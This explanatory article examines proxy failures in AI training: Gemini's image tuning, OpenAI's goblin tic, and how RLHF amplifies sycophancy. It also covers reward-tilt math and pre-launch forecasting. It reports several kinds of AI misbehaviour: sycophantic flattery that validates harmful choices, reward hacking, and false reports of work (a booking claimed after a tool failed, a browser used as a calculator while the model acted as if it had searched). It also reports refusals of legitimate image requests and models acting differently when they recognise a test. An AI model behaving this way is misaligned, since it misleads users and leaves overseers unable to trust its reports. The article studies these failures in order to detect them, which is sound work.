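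Defenders thought the aim was reasonable but the execution poor. Platformer pointed out that Gemini serves people all over the world and often does not know whom they expect to see, so offering several options makes the first attempt more likely to satisfy them. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team and was later fired, wrote in Time that the failure came from neglecting the methods of AI ethics, which include listing foreseeable uses in advance. Pictures of historical groups are an obvious example of such a use. Mitchell credited the developers with foreseeing that the model might over-represent white people, but thought they had applied one solution to every request.

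Both sides accept that Google meant to influence who appeared in its pictures, which Raghavan confirmed. They disagree about whether Google knowingly accepted false pictures to do so. The executive order implies a choice between diversity and accuracy, whereas Google describes an oversight, and no public document shows anyone at the company weighing the two. The critics have a fair point about the refusals to draw white couples, which Google's explanation does not address. Platformer's argument justifies offering several ethnicities when a request leaves open who should appear, but not when someone asks for a German soldier of 1943.

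The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Companies can meet the neutrality standard by being open about any ideological judgements, for example by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Similar disclosure by Google in 2024 could have shown whether a written instruction caused the false pictures.

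### How image generators handle variety now

OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator address the problem more directly, because they treat the two kinds of prompt separately. For open prompts such as "a doctor", the company measured how much the people varied. In GPT-4o's pictures, 67% of the people were white and 79% were men, compared with 90% and 86% in DALL-E 3's. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", where OpenAI expected no variation, it measured how often the people matched expectations. GPT-4o scored 97% and DALL-E 3 92%. A rule that added variety everywhere would improve results on the open prompts but lower this score.

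OpenAI has not continued to publish both kinds of result with every release. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often the system shows forbidden images when prompts try to elicit them. The rate was 1.09% for the larger of two new models and 1.64% for their predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. The card gives no figures for variety, historical accuracy or wrongful refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the new safeguards have made the system too cautious.

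Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* now tells developers that a language model adds detail to their prompts for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, and that they can turn this off. Developers also receive the rewritten text if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. A developer who got a strange picture today could check whether the rewriting was responsible, but this does not prove that Gemini rewrote prompts in February 2024.

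Recent models can still show very little variety in the people they draw. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 1,600 pictures with each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Software classified about 96% of the people in Google's pictures and 97% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classified 94% of the people in Google's pictures as women and 71% of those in OpenAI's as men. Small changes in wording had large effects on OpenAI's model, which drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone".

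This result is not enough to conclude that Google simply removed its tuning after 2024, because Balestrio tested a later model through an API, and the company's app may add instructions of its own. Software that sorts faces into a few racial categories is also crude. The software classified nearly everyone in Google's and OpenAI's pictures as white, even though the skin tones in Google's were darker and more varied.

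### A personality that rewarded goblins

The goblin case began with "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT's settings. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and OpenAI created a reward signal to encourage this style in training. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) traces how that signal led the model to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often.

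OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It has not published the starting rates, so the words may still have been rare.

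After a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with that personality as without it. An internet trend would probably have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

The Nerdy instructions might have produced goblins without any reward, so OpenAI examined the training itself. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Here, "reward tilt" means a difference of this kind between a reward's scores for outputs with and without a trait on the same prompt.

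Even a small increase in score can make a rare word common. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 initially contains a goblin, that such answers score 0.2 points higher on average, and that the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05. Under the formula for the optimal model, goblins would then appear in about 5% of answers. OpenAI has published how often goblins raised the score but not by how much, so no one outside the company can do this calculation with the real figures.

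OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. A likely reason is that the reward was meant to recognise playful writing, and a goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful. OpenAI also says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and some users report seeing goblins as early as April 2025. The reward may therefore have amplified an existing habit, as approval training amplified agreement in the experiments on political views.

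### How the goblins spread

Gemini's tuning needed a condition exempting images of popes and soldiers. OpenAI had already put a suitable condition on the Nerdy reward, applying it only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but ChatGPT's mentions of goblins still spread to other conversations.

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Suppose there were at first ten mentions per 1,000 Nerdy answers and 0.1 per 1,000 other answers. If both rates rise fivefold, they become 50 and 0.5. Most goblins still appear in Nerdy answers, but everyone else sees five times as many as before. The habit could therefore be concentrated in one personality and still spread beyond it.

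A habit can spread this way because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Even if the reward applies only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, training that makes a word more likely after those instructions can also make it more likely after other prompts, unless something in training discourages it there.

Creature words also spread through fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made these words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples uses the words more readily, even if nobody rewards it for them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

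OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy conversations excluded. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The company has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

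For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bars the model from talking about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Without that exception, the instruction would have failed a programmer working on a game about goblins, much as Gemini's tuning failed users who asked for images of popes. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and bring the habit back.

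The mechanism that spread goblins can also spread good habits, though its strength depends on the model and the data. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios also improved a model's behaviour in other areas. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

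A related experiment suggests that words spread in this way only if the reward favours them and the model already uses them often enough to be rewarded. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge with a hidden preference for one animal over another scored a model's outputs, while rules kept the animals' names out of them. In one set-up, words that merely suggested a slug got past the rules. The model used such words in 17.1% of its outputs before training, compared with at most 0.3% for words suggesting any other animal, and the judge's preference for slugs raised the scores of outputs containing them.

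### Why the goblin case is better documented

OpenAI identified the reward that favoured goblins, compared its scores for similar outputs, and tracked the habit during training. Google has published nothing comparable about Gemini. The goblin evidence is also more specific than the evidence about the GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI named several possible causes but published no measurements of their effects.

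The evidence that removing the cause stops the habit is less complete. Goblin mentions fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but this removed the prompt that brought out the habit and did not change the trained model. A better test would train the same model without the Nerdy reward or the contaminated examples, then measure how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI has made both changes to its training but has not published the results.

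It is also unclear how much harm the goblins did. OpenAI says they were delightful or annoying depending on whom one asks, and does not report whether answers with creature metaphors served users worse. People who chose the Nerdy personality had asked for playful language, and some may have enjoyed them. The case for proxy failure is stronger among other users, who received a style they had not requested, although a stray metaphor does a reader very little harm. The explanation of what caused the goblins is fairly strong, but the claim that users were worse off rests mainly on complaints and on OpenAI's decision to suppress the habit.

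All of this comes from the company's own investigation, and outsiders cannot check the figures without its training records. Overuse of "goblin" is unusually easy to investigate, because a program can count the word in millions of answers and find matching outputs that lack it. Flattery has no such marker, so a similar audit of the GPT-4o update would first have needed a reliable way to recognise it.

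## Which proxy failures can be predicted before launch

Before launching a chatbot, a developer could try to predict whether optimising its proxy will cause some fault, which trait will become more common, and how much optimisation will be too much. A prediction that some fault will occur is very unlikely to be wrong, because Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to test for.

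The right amount of optimisation is much harder to predict. When researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges, simple formulas described how quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases. To fit such a formula, a developer must measure the target separately from the proxy at several levels of optimisation, which could take months if the target is users' considered satisfaction. The developer can't reuse the coefficients from another product, because they vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on.

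Predicting which trait will grow is more practical, because a developer can do much of it with only the reward model and a sample of answers from before training.

### The condition for a trait to grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which training makes a trait more common. This is a separate paper from the one by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad on in-context updating. The derivation starts from the formula used above for Gans's example, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results. A higher k again means stronger optimisation pressure.

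Take a single prompt. Let g be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, let r be the score, and let E stand for an average over the reference model's answers. The share of answers with the trait is E[g] before training. After training it is

new share = E[g × e^(kr)] / E[e^(kr)]

Subtracting the old share gives

change in share = (E[g × e^(kr)] − E[g] × E[e^(kr)]) / E[e^(kr)]

The numerator is the covariance between g and e^(kr), and the denominator is always positive. The trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with this exponential of the reward among the answers the model gave before training.

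Training multiplies the odds of the trait by M₁/M₀, where M₁ is the average of e^(kr) among answers with the trait and M₀ is the average among the others. If the model almost never shows the trait on some prompt, training has little to amplify, so a model that almost always states a fact correctly before training is fairly unlikely to learn to deny it.

When optimisation is weak, e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr, and the difference between M₁ and M₀ is close to k times the difference between the two groups' average scores. The direction of change then depends only on the reward tilt, so the trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule that uses an answer's rank instead of its score, so a trait becomes more common if it is over-represented near the top of the ranking.

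### Tracing the tilt to the raters

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a damp patch is only condensation, and 60% of raters prefer any answer that agrees with the user over any answer that corrects the mistake. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so agreeing answers score about 0.41 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of k. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10.

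This tilt can come only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. It depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, so agreement can win most comparisons without creating the tilt. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. Counting how often raters chose the more agreeable answer, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, is therefore only a rough guide to what a reward model will learn.

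Real raters may also make choices that no set of scores can reproduce, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues prove that a rater bias still produces a tilt in the same direction if the bias exceeds a margin that accounts for the reward model's average error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the reward model's estimates are off by two percentage points on average, a 60–40 bias is large enough to guarantee a tilt, but a 53–47 bias isn't.

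Researchers conjecture that the bias toward agreeable answers is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. The data are mixed. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, but only 3.4 points in Anthropic's dataset, where crowdworkers pretended the questions were theirs. When more was at stake for the user, this preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's dataset. Across all claims, though, Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's voters did. The datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

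### When stronger training reverses the direction

The average tilt can give the wrong prediction when training is strong. In one version of the earlier example, the chatbot agrees half the time with the user who blames condensation. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers are bland and score 0, but one in ten is warm and persuasive and scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, so the tilt is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which appears to favour corrections. Strong training can still favour agreement, because the highest-scoring answers are agreeing ones.

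| k | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% |
| 1 | 51.7% |
| 2 | 84.8% |
| 4 | 99.7% |

Agreement becomes rarer at first, but past about k = 0.93 it is more common than before training because the exponential gives increasing weight to the few persuasive answers. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which agreement rises at first but rare, high-scoring corrections eventually reverse the increase.

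A developer who relied on the average tilt, or on a short trial run, would wrongly expect this chatbot to become less sycophantic. Calculating M₁/M₀ at the planned k gives the right answer, but only if the sample includes some of the persuasive answers. If one in 1,000 agreeing answers were persuasive, a sample of 64 agreeing answers would include no persuasive ones 94% of the time. Such a reversal could explain why choosing among 32 drafts reduced some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 while reinforcement learning increased them, though nobody has tested this.

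### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

To find out how common a tilt towards agreement is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added an opinion from the user. For example, the user might ask whether unused muscle becomes fat, then guess that it does. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

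Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no safer. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These figures may be too high. The instructions could have changed the answers' style as well as their content, and a reward model may score an answer higher for the confident, encouraging tone that comes with never hedging. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Also, in about a fifth of the prompts the user suggests the correct answer, so preferring agreement is the right choice.

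The team then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and had a different model write ordinary answers, from which the reward model picked the best of N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. This is partly true by construction, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and pick the answers. The result is still informative because a tilt measured on one model's artificial answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another model's ordinary answers. A developer can therefore get a useful forecast from a test that takes fairly little work.

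### Penalising agreement

If the tilt towards agreement is known, a developer can subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative

In the condensation example, the penalty is zero at k = 0.5, 0.86 at k = 2 and 1.42 at k = 4. The model trained with this penalty agrees no more often than the reference model. Among all models that meet this limit, it is the closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what it would have learned from the reward model.

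The penalty controls only how often the chatbot agrees. At k = 2, it keeps agreement at 50%, but the share of agreeing answers that are warm and persuasive still rises from 10% to 98%. The user would hear the same number of falsehoods in a more convincing form. If the reference model was already sycophantic, the penalty does not remove that sycophancy.

The penalty also depends on a detector that can recognise when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees. The detector could be an AI judge or a small model that reads the chatbot's internal activations. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer to the condensation question goes straight to dehumidifiers without mentioning leaks. The detector becomes part of the proxy, and if it misses such answers, training will favour them because they score well with the reward model and avoid the penalty. Shapira and colleagues expect this problem.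 They did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Reward tilt predicts a change from the reference model, so it misses any fault the reference model already has. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three tests to check whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes a user's opinions, or validates users who ask for personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference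 training.

The answers marked as better in these preference datasets looked more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activations, but that bias did not reliably show up in behaviour. The largest increase in sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in a later stage that used automatically checked rewards and no raters, so a check for rater bias alone would have missed it.

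These results do not rule out preference training as a cause of the problem in products like ChatGPT. The models are small, and none was trained on its own users' clicks. Much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models, which had been through preference training and may have passed on its effects. Even so, a developer should test both the reward and the model as it is before reward training.

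The forecast also depends on which test is used. Tülu 3, one of the three models, became 5.2 points less likely to abandon a correct answer between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, but 8.7 points more likely to echo a user's opinions.

### Conditions that make a failure foreseeable

A developer has to measure reward tilt one trait at a time, so they need to know which traits to check. Some features of a product or its training indicate which failures to expect.

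| Condition | Test before launch |
|---|---|
| People approve of an answer before its consequences appear | Ask the same people to rate the advice again after acting on it |
| Raters cannot check the answer | Have them rate answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong |
| Harm falls on a small group | Report results separately for different kinds of user |
| A rule has no stated exceptions | Test prompts to which the rule should not apply |
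| Reward scores are unusually high | Have people who don't know the scores compare the top answers with ordinary ones |

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their initial advantage in ratings, so early approval was misleading. Some Claude users also regretted messages they had sent on its advice. A second, later rating would reveal such regrets, but not harm that users never connect with the chatbot. Waiting weeks before every update may be impractical, but a company could collect delayed ratings continuously and check whether its reward model predicts them.

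When raters cannot check answers, approval can rise while accuracy stays the same, as in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers can look for this warning sign wherever correct answers exist. Advice about a quarrel has no correct answer to check against, but the *ELEPHANT* test can show how often a chatbot sides with both people.

Averages easily hide harm to a small group, as in the experiment where a model learned to encourage drug use only among the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. Real products may be more prone to this than the tests suggest because they have more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages in which fictional users made questionable claims. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph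 profile of the user before the message raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile made little difference. Developers therefore need to test a chatbot that has memory with that memory filled in.

Gemini's images are the clearest example of a rule without exceptions, and OpenAI's separate tests for "a doctor" and "the founding fathers" are a good way to catch such failures. Rules for AI judges need the same care. Bhattacharjee and colleagues screened a list of 3,602 values for ones that made a judge prefer sycophantic answers. In their training experiment, 20 values from the list each increased inappropriate agreement, as the screening had predicted, although the average effect was only 3 percentage points. Reading the rules would also have helped, since the largest effect, 6 points,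 came from a rule for supportiveness that rewarded answers that "validate their views".

Unusually high scores are a weaker sign. Meta's version 12 had a record win rate but disappointing use, while version 14 also scored high and did well. It is still worth reading the highest-scoring answers, because if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, its worst errors will be among those answers. In the condensation example, every answer that scores 3 is sycophantic, even though the average tilt favours corrections. Reading the top answers would show what stronger training would produce.

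### Reading traits from a model's activations

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. Lambert explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Developers can then monitor how strongly the trait is present, or suppress it by shifting the activations in the opposite direction.

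The same technique can screen data before training. Yang and colleagues used a closely related method to look for sycophancy in the datasets used to train their three models. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets about personas tended to score higher than others. These scores suggest which datasets to investigate, but they don't prove that those datasets caused sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy direction to the models' activations raised sycophancy by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale in one model but by only 0.8 in another, so the direction does not always influence behaviour much.

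*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a more basic limit, which is that a detector with preset traits cannot flag a failure that nobody anticipated. Its researchers used vectors for eight traits to compare two kinds of training text that taught a model false facts. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two kinds for every fact, and the researchers could not tell whether this signal reflected the misalignment they were studying.

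Developers can also look for whatever the reward model scores highly, instead of starting from a list. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores developers can trace to a small number of features, each ideally with a single meaning. If one of those features had been "mentions a mythical creature", an engineer auditing the Nerdy reward might have noticed it before training. Someone would still have to read through the features and recognise this one as a problem.

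### Simulating a launch

OpenAI has developed a test that uses real conversations instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted how often the replies showed misbehavior. After the launch, the same grader examined real replies from the new model so the team could check its forecasts.

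The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in seven.

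The simulation was less successful at predicting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It underestimated emotional reliance, the category closest to the harms that people attribute to sycophantic chatbots, forecasting 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 32.1. The previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been a slightly better forecast. Many of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in the tools available to the model. The researchers expect to fix some of these differences.

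Models can often recognise a fixed set of test questions as a test and may behave differently as a result. Simulated conversations are harder to tell from real ones. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Simulation can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 had a habit, which OpenAI had not anticipated, of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have found this before launch, but this is a single case, and the team checked it only afterwards.

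Rare harms are still hard to predict. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method also shows only the model's next reply, so it can estimate how often a new version flatters people, but not whether flattery makes them return more often or leaves them worse off a month later.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. This version correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

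### Who warned of approval-seeking models

Several researchers warned about approval-seeking models long before ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compared training a powerful model to hiring someone whose motives are hard to judge. One type of candidate, the Sycophant, performs well because it wants short-term approval, even when getting it causes long-term harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* made the related argument that advanced models could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward.

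These warnings were about the right kind of proxy, but they concerned much more capable future systems and didn't describe what the fault would look like in a product. Cotra's Sycophant also does more than flatter, so the model that learned to report a successful booking after its tool had failed fits the idea better than one that praises a soggy cereal café.

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published a repeatable test for one form of sycophancy. According to Yang and colleagues, who reused the test, a user gives some personal background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. Perez and colleagues found that chatbots echo their users. The test was public for more than two years before the April update, but it did not cover praise for bad plans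 or support for stopping medication, so a model could have done well on it and still failed as GPT-4o did.

The most specific warning came from the 2024 experiments that trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. They used the same kind of signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 and showed that a model could learn to validate harmful choices while its scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed. But experiments with simulated users could not predict how real users would rate responses or how much weight a company would give those ratings.

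By early 2025, OpenAI could have predicted the direction of the failure and tested for it, though not how large the failure would be or which update would make it obvious. OpenAI later wrote that it had not treated people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as a primary focus at the time. That use made the flattery more dangerous, and testing the model alone would not have revealed that people were using it this way.

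The goblins are a different case, because no known warning mentioned them. Researchers did know that training amplifies the easiest ways to score well, such as longer answers or more formatting, so someone might have predicted that a reward for playfulness would produce a verbal tic. But the theory gives no reason to expect goblins in particular, and a developer can't measure whether the reward favors a word without first thinking of that word. OpenAI thought of it only because a safety researcher happened to notice it.

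A broader comparison could have found the model's growing use of "goblin" sooner. A developer can give the same prompts to the old and new models and list every word whose frequency has changed, without choosing words in advance. The list would be long, since thousands of words vary slightly between versions, and someone would have to decide which changes matter. OpenAI did not find the first rise in "goblin" especially alarming.

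### Hindsight and forecasts on record

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects any search for early warnings, because a reader in 2026 looks for papers about sycophancy, not papers about faults that never caused trouble. Cotra's essay also described the Schemer, which performs well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Nobody attributes the April update to scheming, so quoting only the passage about Sycophants makes the essay look more precise than it was. OpenAI withdrew only one update of GPT-4o, but general warnings about approval applied equally to all of them.

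OpenAI measured the Nerdy reward's preference for goblins after it knew that goblins were the problem. The measurement is good evidence about the cause, but it does not show that the same audit would have picked out goblins beforehand. Among thousands of words, the reward would have favored many to some degree, and most of those probably never became a noticeable habit.

Developers can reduce hindsight bias by recording their forecasts before they see the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, registering their predictions, scoring method and statistical tests in March 2026. They revised the predictions in April, after the launch but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later discovered that someone had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 cases per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made the simulation look better than assuming no change,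 and correcting it removed that advantage. Readers can see the effect of the correction because the original forecasts were on record.

A company could register forecasts about sycophancy in the same way, by publishing the reward tilt for a list of traits before training and the change in each trait afterwards. Readers could then judge the method on every trait with a strong tilt, including any that did not grow, which would count against it.
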